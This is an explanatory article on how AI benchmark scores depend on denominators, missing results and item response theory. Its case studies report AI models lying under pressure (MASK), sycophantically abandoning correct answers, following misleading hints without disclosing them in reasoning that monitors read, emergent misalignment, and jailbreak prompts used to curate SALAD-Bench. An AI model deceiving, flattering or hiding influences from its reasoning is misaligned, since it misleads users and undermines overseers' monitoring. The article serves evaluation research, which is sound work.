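| Passes only sometimes | Either | Unstable: repeat the tests on the same answer |

Repeat runs matter because many faults are intermittent. Suppose a correct solution fails 10% of the time because a test depends on a slow connection. One trial of the reference solution will usually pass, and five in a row will pass 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing such a fault to below 5% takes 29 trials. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is 14,500 test runs, but they cost far less than the evaluation because they don't use a model.

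When a task turns out to be unstable, the evaluator should rerun the tests on the model's original answer. Asking for a new answer gives the model a second attempt that other models may not have had.

The evaluator also has to check every task, preferably before running any model on the benchmark. Checking only the tasks a model failed inflates its score. Suppose 20 of 500 tasks are unstable, and a model passes 350 of the 480 stable tasks and 8 of the 20 unstable ones. Its score on the stable tasks is 72.9%. If the evaluator investigates only failures, it will drop the 12 unstable tasks the model failed and keep the 8 it passed, raising the score to 73.4%, a bigger difference than GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1.

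A reference solution can't reveal every fault. It tests only the grading, so it may pass even if the model had no working tools while writing its answer. The evaluator needs to read some of the model's logs to catch that. A reference solution will also pass a test that wrongly rejects every other correct answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Pylint task whose tests require a function name that isn't in the problem description. The developers' own fix uses that name and passes, but a model that fixes the bug in some other way fails.

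To find faults like this, OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that the model didn't solve consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That is more than three times the number OpenAI had omitted for infrastructure reasons, and the flawed tasks had passed the original human review. The repeat runs could only identify tasks worth examining, because an inconsistent result may come from an unfair test, an unstable machine or a problem at the edge of the model's ability.

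OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen the answers. The tasks come from public code that companies use for training, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain also rated SWE-bench Verified's risk of contamination as high, and thought it was limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

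Other companies' scores kept rising on the full suite. *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of published results, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% on all 500 tasks, averaged over five trials. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have solved at least about 50 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the original fixes or guessed well what the developers did. Its score also leaves only about 30 failures. If an evaluator's infrastructure could not run 23 of those tasks and the evaluator dropped them, the same model would score 98.4%.

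## Items counted only when the model behaves in a certain way

A conditional metric is a rate computed only over the items on which the model being tested first behaved in a specified way. For example, *MetaPI*'s effective rate counts only the attacks that reached the agent. Every model gets the same prompts, but the denominator can differ between models because it depends on how each one behaves.

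*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy both on all questions and on only those a model answers. Its multiple-choice test asks models to pick out safe or unsafe responses, and some models often refuse to answer. Google's Gemini Pro refused 43.9% of the questions. It was right on 44.2% of all the questions, but on 78.7% of those it answered. It ranks fourth of the eight models compared if refusals count against it and second if they don't. The 44.2% figure describes how useful the model would be for this task, while the 78.7% figure is better evidence of whether it can tell safe responses from unsafe ones, though only on the questions it answered.

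### Young's study of reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers want to read it for signs of trouble. That works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, which researchers call *faithfulness*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured faithfulness in 12 open-weight models from nine families.

Young took 300 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All have four options. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then six more times, each time with a different misleading hint. For any one question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random:

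- a Stanford professor supposedly favoured it
- the model itself had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation
- Young moved it to first place in the list, without adding any text
- tags that looked like the question's metadata gave it as the answer
- an automated grader supposedly expected it
- someone had supposedly found it by breaking into the answer key

That made 5,976 runs without a hint and 35,856 with one, or 41,832 in all.

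A case counts toward the faithfulness rate only if the hint worked, meaning that the model changed its answer to the hinted one. This left 10,276 cases, all from the five hints that add text. Reordering the options was excluded because it worked only 186 times and gives a model no text to mention. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

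*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, reports the number of cases for each model. Each model received 2,490 prompts with a text hint. The hint worked on 1,308 prompts for Qwen3.5-27B but on 554 for MiniMax-M2.5. A model that resists hints therefore has a smaller denominator, which makes its score less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.7 for MiniMax.

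Young's accuracy figures, which come from the runs without hints, also have a conditional denominator, because they cover only the questions on which Young's code could read an answer. The number of unreadable answers ranged from 0 to 58 per model. With 58 of 498 unreadable, accuracy on the full set could vary by 11.6 points, depending on how many of those answers were correct. The unreadable answers may also be unevenly split between MMLU and GPQA. Step-3.5-Flash scored 89.6% on MMLU and 81.6% on GPQA, which would average 86.4% with the original mix of questions, but its published overall accuracy is 87.0%. Most of its unreadable answers were therefore probably on GPQA, the harder benchmark.

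### The same results per prompt

The faithfulness rate doesn't reflect how often a model followed the hints. Putting that back takes one multiplication:

undisclosed influence per prompt = share of prompts on which the hint worked × (1 − faithfulness rate)

The last two columns of this table are approximate calculations from Young's published figures, not results that Young reports.

| Model | Cases where a text hint worked | Faithfulness rate | Undisclosed influence per prompt, from case counts | The same, from published influence rates |
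|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 17.2% | 16.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 14.8% | 13.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar conditional faithfulness rates, but R1 followed hints about twice as often. It therefore followed a hint without disclosing it on about 12% of prompts, compared with 6% for MiniMax. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest faithfulness rate of the 12 models, nearly 29 points below Qwen3.5-27B's. But because it followed far fewer hints, its share of prompts with an undisclosed hint was slightly lower than Qwen's.

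The last column is lower because the published influence rates (41.2% for R1, 20.2% for MiniMax, 44.6% for Qwen, 36.8% for QwQ and 22.4% for Seed) average over all six hints, including the reordering hint, which rarely worked. The faithfulness rates cover only the five text hints, so the case counts match them better.

The published influence rates may also leave out some runs. OLMo-3-7B's rate is 26.3%, which would be 786 cases if it covered all 2,988 of that model's hinted prompts. But the model had 580 cases with text hints and at most 186 with reordering, which is the total for all 12 models, so it had no more than 766. Its rate must therefore cover fewer prompts, perhaps because some answers were unreadable. The calculation from case counts treats the omitted prompts as ones where the hint failed, so its result may be slightly too low.

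The choice of judge matters at least as much as the denominator. In the companion paper, Young also scored the same 10,276 cases with a more lenient method, which searched for telltale phrases and used three AI judges for the rest. Under this method, the disclosure rate was 98.9% for Qwen and 37.1% for Seed. Undisclosed influence per prompt would then be about 0.6% for Qwen and 15.5% for Seed, so Seed would be much worse on both measures. R1 and MiniMax would be close, at 2.5% and 2.0%. The two methods differ most on the professor hint, where the lenient method counts almost any mention of the professor, while the stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, checks for signs that the model relied on the professor's view. Anyone who uses the per-prompt figures to prefer MiniMax to R1, or Seed to Qwen, is therefore also relying on the stricter judge.

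### What the conditional rate is good for

The conditional rate measures how likely a model's reasoning is to reveal an improper influence when one sways its answer. A developer who plans to monitor reasoning needs to know this. The per-prompt figure can't replace it, because that figure can improve without the model's reasoning becoming any more revealing. If R1's developers trained it to ignore half the hints it now follows, the share of prompts with undisclosed influence would fall from 12% to 6%, but a monitor reading its reasoning might be just as likely to miss each remaining case.

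The per-prompt figure estimates how often people would get an answer swayed by a hint, with no warning, if they faced the same mix of questions and hints. Young's mix is unlikely to match real use, since every hinted prompt contained a misleading hint. The influence rate alone is enough to support a claim that a model resists misleading hints. All three figures are useful, and any two can be used to calculate the third.

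Readers who see only the final answer need a separate figure for how often it mentions the hint. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. A high faithfulness rate is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user would be told.

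Even as a measure of openness, the conditional rate can mislead in comparisons between models, because the models followed different hints. GPT-OSS-120B disclosed 96.0% of its cases with the grader hint but only 16.7% of those with the earlier-conversation hint. Its overall rate of 84.9%, the second highest, therefore depends on how many of its cases came from each hint. Giving the five hints equal weight cuts its rate to 65.1%, which puts it fifth. Equal weights remove the effect of the mix of hints, but the models still followed each hint on different questions.

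Some of the counted cases may be chance switches. A model that wavers between two options might land on the hinted one without being influenced by the hint, and its reasoning would then be right to leave the hint out. Young set the models to minimise randomness but ran each question only once without a hint, so the results don't show how often answers change without one. Suppose 50 of R1's cases and 50 of MiniMax's were chance switches with no mention of the hint. Removing them would raise R1's rate from 74.8% to about 78% and MiniMax's from 73.1% to about 80%, which would reverse their order. MiniMax's rate would rise more because it has fewer counted cases.

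*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete instead of unfaithful, since a written explanation can't include everything that affected an answer. When they sampled many answers to the same hinted questions, the chance that at least one sample from one small model mentioned the professor reached almost 90% within 16 samples. Extra samples made little difference for hints given through metadata or marks beside an option. "Undisclosed" is therefore a safer label than "unfaithful" for cases where the reasoning omits the hint.

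Their experiment also shows how conditions can accumulate. They counted only samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, then left out any question with fewer than 32 such samples out of 128, so the results describe only questions on which the hint worked fairly often. Another of their tests requires the model to give the same answer with and without its reasoning. For one combination of model, dataset and hint type, no cases met all the conditions, so there was no rate to report.

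### MASK and answers without a belief

Honesty tests have a similar problem, because a model can't lie about something it has no view on. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a checkable fact. Most examples also include three neutral questions about the fact, plus two indirect ones if the question is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and contradicting them under pressure counts as a lie.

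If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief. They keep these examples and those with evasive answers in the denominator, and count both as not lying. The honesty score is the share of all examples on which the model didn't lie.

By this measure, the most honest model in the full results is Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest, with a score of 86.9%. It lied on 13.1% of the examples, was honest on only 13.9%, and either evaded the question or had no stable belief on the other 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%. It lied on 26.6% of the examples and was honest on 47.6%.

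The published table doesn't separate evasions from missing beliefs, so it only gives bounds on how often each model lies when it has a belief. If all of Llama's other responses were evasions, it lied on 13.1% of the examples where it had a belief. If it had no belief in any of those cases, it lied on 48.5%. Claude's range, 26.6% to 35.8%, falls inside Llama's, so the table doesn't show which model is more prone to lie about what it knows.

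Dropping the evasions would be a mistake, because a model can avoid lying by declining to answer. Dropping the examples where the model has no belief is easier to defend, and Ren and colleagues do this in an appendix. In their main results, models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60 across 27 models. Without the no-belief examples, the correlation is weaker but still negative, and it disappears on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. Part of the apparent decline in honesty among larger models therefore comes from smaller models having fewer beliefs to contradict.

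Both versions are useful. A company that wants to know how often a model will lie in situations like these should keep every example. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is willing to contradict its beliefs should exclude the examples where it has no belief, and report how many were excluded.

### Sycophancy tests that start from a right answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. One way to test it is to ask a question, tell the model that its answer is wrong, and see whether it changes its answer. An evaluator may reasonably count only questions that the model got right at first, because a model that drops a wrong answer after an objection may be doing what it should.

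Counting only the questions a model answers correctly gives more capable models a larger and harder set. In a hypothetical example, a strong and a weak model take the same 100 questions, and the strong model correctly answers every question the weak one does. Its set therefore includes all of the weak model's questions, plus any others it gets right.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
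| Right at first | 90 | 40 |
| Gave way after the objection | 27 | 10 |
| Conditional sycophancy rate | 30% | 25% |
| Gave way on the 40 questions both got right | 6 (15%) | 10 (25%) |
| Still right at the end | 63 | 30 |

The weak model looks less sycophantic because it is tested only on easy questions, where it has the most reason to be confident. On those same questions, the strong model abandons its right answers less often than the weak model does. The strong model's overall rate is higher because it is also tested on 50 harder questions, where it abandons its right answer 21 times. The weak model isn't tested on those questions because it didn't answer them correctly.

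Dividing by all 100 questions wouldn't fix the comparison. The strong model would have a rate of 27% and the weak one 10%, which rewards the weak model for being wrong from the start. The number of questions each model still gets right after an objection is a fair measure of its reliability in that situation, but it mixes knowledge with firmness.

The professor in Young's hint is always wrong, so the model's first answer doesn't have to be right, and a switch from one wrong option to another can also count as influence. The model's knowledge still matters a little, because a model that chose the hinted option before seeing any hint can't switch to it. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, this would exclude about 11% of the questions for OLMo-3-7B, the least accurate of the 12 models, and 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most accurate.

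### Coherence cut-offs in studies of emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The same training can also make the model ramble or write nonsense, so researchers commonly have an AI judge score each answer from 0 to 100 separately for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) explains that the coherence requirement keeps garbled text from counting as misaligned.

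The coherence floor may remove incoherent answers from the numerator only, or from the denominator as well. A second paper called *Position*, subtitled *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), reports enough data to calculate both rates. It tested models trained on harmless but unusual preferences, with 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 answers per dataset. After training on aesthetic preferences, 918 answers were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, or 5.9%. After training on a taste for toilet humour and the like, 1,039 were coherent and 47 of those were misaligned, or 4.5%. Over all 1,200 answers, the rates are 4.5% and 3.9%. Counting every answer removes more than half of the gap between the two datasets, because training on aesthetic preferences produced more incoherent answers.

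The choice of denominator can decide whether misalignment seems to rise or fall. Suppose a model gives 80 coherent answers out of 100, of which 20 are misaligned. After more training, it gives only 20 coherent answers out of 100, of which 15 are misaligned. Misalignment has risen from 25% to 75% of coherent answers, but fallen from 20% to 15% of all answers. The second figure measures how often the model gives an answer that is both coherent and misaligned, so it may fall simply because the model has become less coherent.

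Nadaf's main result is better supported because the paper also reports coherence. Blocking a certain pattern of internal activity during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% of all judged answers to zero. The average coherence score also rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so the model didn't reach zero by becoming incoherent.

Both the cut-off and the judge's instructions can determine which answers count. Nadaf accepts a coherence score of exactly 50, while the other *Position* paper requires more than 50. If a judge tends to give round numbers, that difference could affect many answers. Under the instructions printed in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the judge should ignore whether an answer is correct but reserve a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. A model that makes things up could therefore get a lower coherence score, and a strict enough cut-off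 would remove some of its worst answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful version of the method in EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. The paper compares each model before and after training and reports changes in coherence, capability and refusals alongside misalignment. It also checks whether models rank in the same order under different cut-offs.

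They treat refusals differently depending on the behaviour. For dangerous or abusive content, a refusal is the right response, so it stays in the denominator. For sycophancy, deception, hallucination and discrimination, they compare the answer with a reference, and they drop refusals because there is no answer to compare. This is sensible for judging the answers a model gives, but it can hide a change in how many bad answers users get. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 sycophancy prompts before training and answers 10 of the other 50 sycophantically. After training, it refuses none and gives 20 sycophantic answers. The sycophancy rate is 20% both times, although users now get twice as many sycophantic answers. The change shows up in the separate refusal rate, which falls from 50% to zero.

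### Choosing the items in advance

An evaluator can also use models' behaviour to choose the items once, before the comparison starts, so that every model has the same denominator. Li and colleagues did this for the hardest part of SALAD-Bench. They put about 21,000 harmful questions to a panel of models and removed those that the panel usually refused, along with some that it refused about half the time, leaving about 4,000. They rewrote these with known attack methods, such as prompts that people had designed to get around safety training, to produce about 240,000 candidates. They then tested the candidates on the panel and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the largest share of its models.

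This kind of curation usefully avoids questions that nearly every model refuses, since those do little to distinguish models. But the selected questions are about 2% of the candidates, and Li and colleagues picked them because the attacks worked, so a score on them doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. Gemini Pro was safe on 88.3% of the original questions and 20.0% of the selected ones.

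The set also depends on the panel's weaknesses. If eight of ten panel models are vulnerable to role-play and the other two to strings of odd characters, most of the selected questions will use role-play. A new model that is vulnerable to role-play will then look much less safe than one that is vulnerable to odd characters, even if the two would fail equally often across all the candidate questions.

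The Llama 2 results indicate roughly how large the effect of tuning can be. On the original questions, the 7-billion-parameter version was safe 96.5% of the time and the 13-billion version 96.8%. On the selected attacks, they scored 18.2% and 65.7%. Li and colleagues mark the smaller model's score as unsuitable for comparison because they generated the attacks using that model as the target. Any other tested model on the panel was at a smaller disadvantage, since its own unsafe answers helped to select the questions. A model released later has no such disadvantage, which may explain part of its apparent improvement over the panel's models.

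## Comparing models that were given different items

The most reliable way to compare models is to run them all on the same items. An evaluator can't always do that, because a developer may have withdrawn one of the models, or only other people's published results may be available. The evaluator can still adjust the comparison in several ways. Each either narrows the claim or substitutes an assumption for the missing results, so the right one depends on the claim the comparison has to support.

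### The common subset

The evaluator can rescore all the models on the common subset, which contains only the items in every model's counted set. Because this comparison doesn't use the missing results, it needs no assumptions about them, but it also can't support claims about them. In the invented 200-item suite, Model A's lead of 98% to 92% over Model B applies only to text prompts.

The common subset shrinks quickly as the evaluator adds models. If each of 20 models is missing a different random 5% of the items, only about 36% are common to all of them. When filters cause the gaps, the remaining items also aren't a random sample, because an item stays only if every model could take it. Adding one text-only model to a table of models with vision removes the image items from every model's score, which can change the ranking of the models that took them.

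The evaluator can keep all the items and drop models instead. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Some of its analyses needed a result for every model on every item, so they left out 30% of the models: 23 that had no results for an entire benchmark and another 35 for which grading had failed on at least one item.

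Comparing models two at a time, on the items both were given, is a compromise. If each model is missing a random 5% of items, any two models still share about 90% of the suite. But different pairs are compared on different items, so the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

### Scoring every assigned item

An evaluator can also keep every item for every model and score all missing results the same way, either as failures or as passes. Clinical trials have a similar rule, called *intention to treat*, under which researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

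Dropping a model's hardest items biases a benchmark comparison in the same way that leaving out patients who stop treatment biases a drug trial. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug and 100 to a placebo. In the drug group, 30 patients stop because of side effects, including many of the sickest. Of the 70 who continue, 56 recover, or 80%, compared with 65 of the 100 in the placebo group. Only 6 of the 30 who stopped recover, so the recovery rate for everyone assigned to the drug is 62%, slightly below the placebo. The drug looks better when the trial counts only those who finished, because that compares the healthier part of the drug group with the whole placebo group.

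The analogy is limited because researchers can follow up patients who stopped treatment and record whether they recovered, but an item that never reached the model has no outcome, so the evaluator has to assign one. Researchers face the same problem when they lose touch with patients. In stop-smoking trials, for example, they often count anyone they can't reach as still smoking.

That rule makes sense for benchmarks when the assigned outcome is what a user would experience. A coding agent that crashes hasn't fixed the fault, so counting the crash as a failure is right for a claim about how many tasks the agent completes. A text-only product can't receive harmful pictures, so counting those items as passes is also right. Neither a pass nor a failure makes sense for an item that the evaluator's own server failed to run.

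Counting missing items as failures is not always cautious, because it can hide a dangerous ability, as with the Cybench challenges. It can also skew a comparison if one model is missing more items than the other. If one model is missing 2 items out of 100 and its rival is missing 12, the rule could lower the first model's score by up to 2 points and the rival's by up to 12. If the same model stays ahead even under the worst-case bounds, the choice of rule doesn't affect the ranking.

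### Separate scores by category

Sometimes it's better to report each category separately than to combine the results. Model A would then have 98% for text, 75% for tools and 65% for images, while Model B would have 92% for text and blanks for the other two. The blanks show which categories can't be compared. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 does this in its results table, which lists another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as "N/A" on ExploitBench.

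Separate scores also show trade-offs that an average hides. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which did well on the refusal tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If a suite consists mostly of refusal tests, a model can therefore raise its average by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

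Separate category scores are less precise than a single average because each is based on fewer items. HarmBench's items fall into seven subject areas, and the smallest that Stewart and colleagues list has only 22 items. At HarmBench's average pass rate of 67%, the 95% margin on a score from 22 items is about 20 points either way. There may also be no overall winner, so someone who has to pick one model must decide how much weight to give each category. In a single average, those weights are already set implicitly.

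### Combining ranks from an incomplete table

If an overall order is necessary, the evaluator can combine the models' ranks instead of their scores. Himmi and colleagues developed a way to do this when some systems have no score on some tasks. It works as follows:

1. For each task, put the systems that have a score in order.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps this order and inserts the other systems anywhere. If A beat B and C has no score, there are three: C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C.
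3. For each pair of systems, find the share of these rankings in which one is above the other. A is always above B, while C is above A in one of the three and above B in two. If neither system in a pair has a score, the share is one half.
4. Add up the shares over all the tasks and rank the systems by their totals. This last step is a standard voting method called the Borda count.

Listing every ranking would take too long for more than about ten systems, so Himmi and colleagues derive a formula that gives the shares directly.

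Under this method, a system with no score on a task gets, on average, the middle rank for that task, which is 5.5 when there are ten systems. When there are *n* systems in total and *k* of them have scores, the system in place *r* among those *k* gets an average rank of *r*(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1).

In one example, Himmi and colleagues remove 18 of the 40 scores for ten systems on four groups of tasks from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. This table compares their method with averaging the remaining scores. Their printed ranking omits M6, but the formula puts it ninth.

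| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Retrieval | Place by average | Place by combined ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3 | 1 |
| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 2 | 7 |
| M5 | – | – | – | – | 10 | 6 |
| M6 | 87.9 | 75.6 | – | 91.9 | 4 | 9 |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |
| M9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | – | 89.0 | 5 | 10 |

Averaging puts M7 first because its only score is in retrieval, where scores are high. Combining ranks puts M0 first, which is sensible because M0 came first in all three groups it took. But it also puts M5, which has no scores, sixth, ahead of four systems that do. This would be a serious flaw on a public leaderboard, because a developer whose model would come last on a task could improve the model's rank there from 10 to 5.5 by not submitting a result.

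In their main experiments, Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from complete tables of results and checked how well each method recovered the ranking it had given on the complete table. The task-level data came from four collections of language tasks, the largest with 105 systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With between 5% and 40% of the scores missing, combining ranks gave a tau more than 0.1 higher than averaging did. The two methods often disagreed, with a tau between their rankings of 0.17 to 0.36. They chose the same winner 10% of the time on one collection and 52% on another.

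They also tested the method on individual items, using a dataset of over 131 million scores, and again found it more stable than averaging. The evaluator can rank the systems on every item and combine all the rankings at once, or first combine them into one ranking per task and then combine the task rankings. Ranks ignore the scale of the scores, which helps when tasks use different metrics. They also discard the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30.

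Their formula for uncertainty gives the number of comparisons a ranking needs. With the error level set at 5%, 100 comparisons between two systems give a margin of about 12 percentage points, so one system has to win more than 62% of them. Neither this margin nor the experiments cover scores that are missing because the system would have done badly.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the technical reports of 117 models to rank 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave and how widely developers use them. When the team removed 5% of the models at random, the new ranking correlated at 0.996 with the original. The correlation fell to 0.981 with 20% removed and to 0.926 with 60% removed, when an average of between seven and eight of the original top ten benchmarks stayed in the top ten. This is encouraging evidence that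 a ranking based on a large table can stay stable when data are missing at random, but it too concerns the order of benchmarks, not of models.

Zhu and colleagues also estimate each model's ability from how often it beats the others, and they reduce the estimate for models with results on few benchmarks. Under their formula, a model with results on 10 of the other 157 benchmarks keeps about 83% of its win rate, and one with results on 60 keeps about 95%. The reduction gives developers some reason to report more results, but it also lowers the rank of a model that nobody has had time to test.

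### Filling gaps with estimates

Imputation fills in each missing result with an estimate. Suppose Model B could take the tool and image items after all, but its evaluator ran out of money before running them. B was 6 points behind A on text, so the evaluator might assume the same gap on the other 100 items. A was safe on 71 of those, which gives B an estimated 65. B's estimated full-suite score is then (92 + 65) ÷ 200, or 78.5%, well below its published 92%.

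The estimate depends on B's deficit being the same for tools and pictures as for text, and on A being a good guide to B. Results from more models would at least show whether deficits usually carry over from text to tools and pictures. The evaluator should also fill the gaps many times with different plausible results and report how much the score varies, because readers can't tell a single filled-in number from a measured one. This variation won't include the risk that the assumption of equal deficits is wrong.

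Which models have gaps in their results can also matter. According to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab, the pattern of gaps is informative because newer models tend to be more capable. If evaluators run only the newest models on a benchmark, for example, a simple average of the scores will make the benchmark look easier than it is. An estimate has to separate item difficulty from the ability of the models tested.

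### Item response theory

IRT does this by estimating both at once. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty δ:

chance of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

In an invented example, a suite has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Model X took only the easy items, Model Y took only the hard ones, and Model Z took both.

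| Model | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Raw score | Estimated full-suite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 of 100 | not run (estimate: 35) | 80% | 58% |
| Y | not run (estimate: 88) | 50 of 100 | 50% | 69% |
| Z | 73 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 50% | 50% |

Z's results show how much harder the second group is. Its odds of passing are 73 to 27 on an easy item and 27 to 73 on a hard one, so they fall by a factor of about 7.3. The one-parameter model applies the same factor to every AI model. X's odds on the easy items are 80 to 20, or 4, so its odds on the hard ones are 4 divided by 7.3, or about 0.55, which is a 35% chance of passing. Y's odds on the hard items are 1, so its odds on the easy ones are about 7.3, which is an 88% chance. Y is therefore ahead of X on the full suite, although its raw score is 30 points lower.

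Without Z, or some other link between the two groups, no calculation could show whether X scored higher because it is the better model or because its items were easier.

Even with Z, X could still be the better model, because Y's estimated ability is 0.60 units higher with a 95% margin of error of about 0.89. If the evaluator knew the item difficulties exactly, the margin would be 0.63, still slightly more than Y's lead. A raw gap of 30 points on 100 items each would normally show which model is better, but it can't when the models share no items.

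The one-parameter model also assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model instead gives each item its own sharpness, called discrimination. If the hard items in the example were twice as sharp as the easy ones, Y's lead on the full suite would shrink from 11 points to 3. If they were half as sharp, it would grow to 17. Statistical tests rejected equal sharpness on all eight of the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, and sharpness varied about tenfold within each benchmark. An evaluator filling gaps in a safety benchmark should therefore at least check whether the two-parameter model gives a different answer.

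IRT works best when the evaluator chooses which items to leave out. In adaptive testing, the software picks each new item based on the model's answers so far, so different models take different items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way could estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. If the IRT model is right, the gaps don't bias the result, because they depend only on answers the evaluator has already seen. The gaps left by a provider's filter can bias it because they don't depend only on those answers.

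Reliable estimates are harder to get for AI benchmarks than for school exams, which thousands of pupils may take. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have many more items and far fewer test-takers, whose abilities may be bunched together. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their set of models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 AdvBench items that looked sharpest in one half kept only 28% of their sharpness in the other. Adding mild assumptions about which values were plausible raised this to 68%.

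Evaluators already use IRT for public comparisons. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses IRT to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. CAISI also uses IRT, and its 2026 reports show several repairs in practice.

### How CAISI handled DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including a set of 285 hacking challenges. It reports a score of 32% on the challenges, but according to a footnote, CAISI imputed this score from a subset of them using item response theory (IRT). GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller US model, also has a score of 32%, without the footnote. The models appear tied, although one score is partly an estimate.

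The footnote is good practice, but it leaves out how many challenges the model took and how CAISI chose them. If CAISI picked them at random, the plain pass rate would have been an unbiased estimate. If the chosen challenges were easier or harder than the rest, the result depends on the one-parameter statistical model that CAISI used to estimate overall ability.

The imputation also depends on which other results went into it. CAISI's overall fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, including maths and science. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 in those two domains but scored 16 points lower on a software-engineering test and 17 points lower on abstract reasoning. An ability estimate based on all five domains could therefore predict its hacking performance poorly. CAISI doesn't say whether it used this fit for the imputation or one restricted to cyber tasks.

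CAISI reprinted the imputed score of 32% in July without a standard error, although the other models' scores on the same benchmark now had standard errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points. Running all 285 challenges would have given a standard error of about 2.8 points, and running a random 100 would have given about 4.7. An error of 4.7 points is large enough to matter for GLM-5.2's lead of about 7 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro. The July assessment made one clear improvement by fitting overall ability and cyber ability separately.

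CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on a common subset, counting only the tasks that both models solved. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and it was cheaper on five. CAISI left out the other two benchmarks, one because its scoring isn't simply pass or fail and one because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

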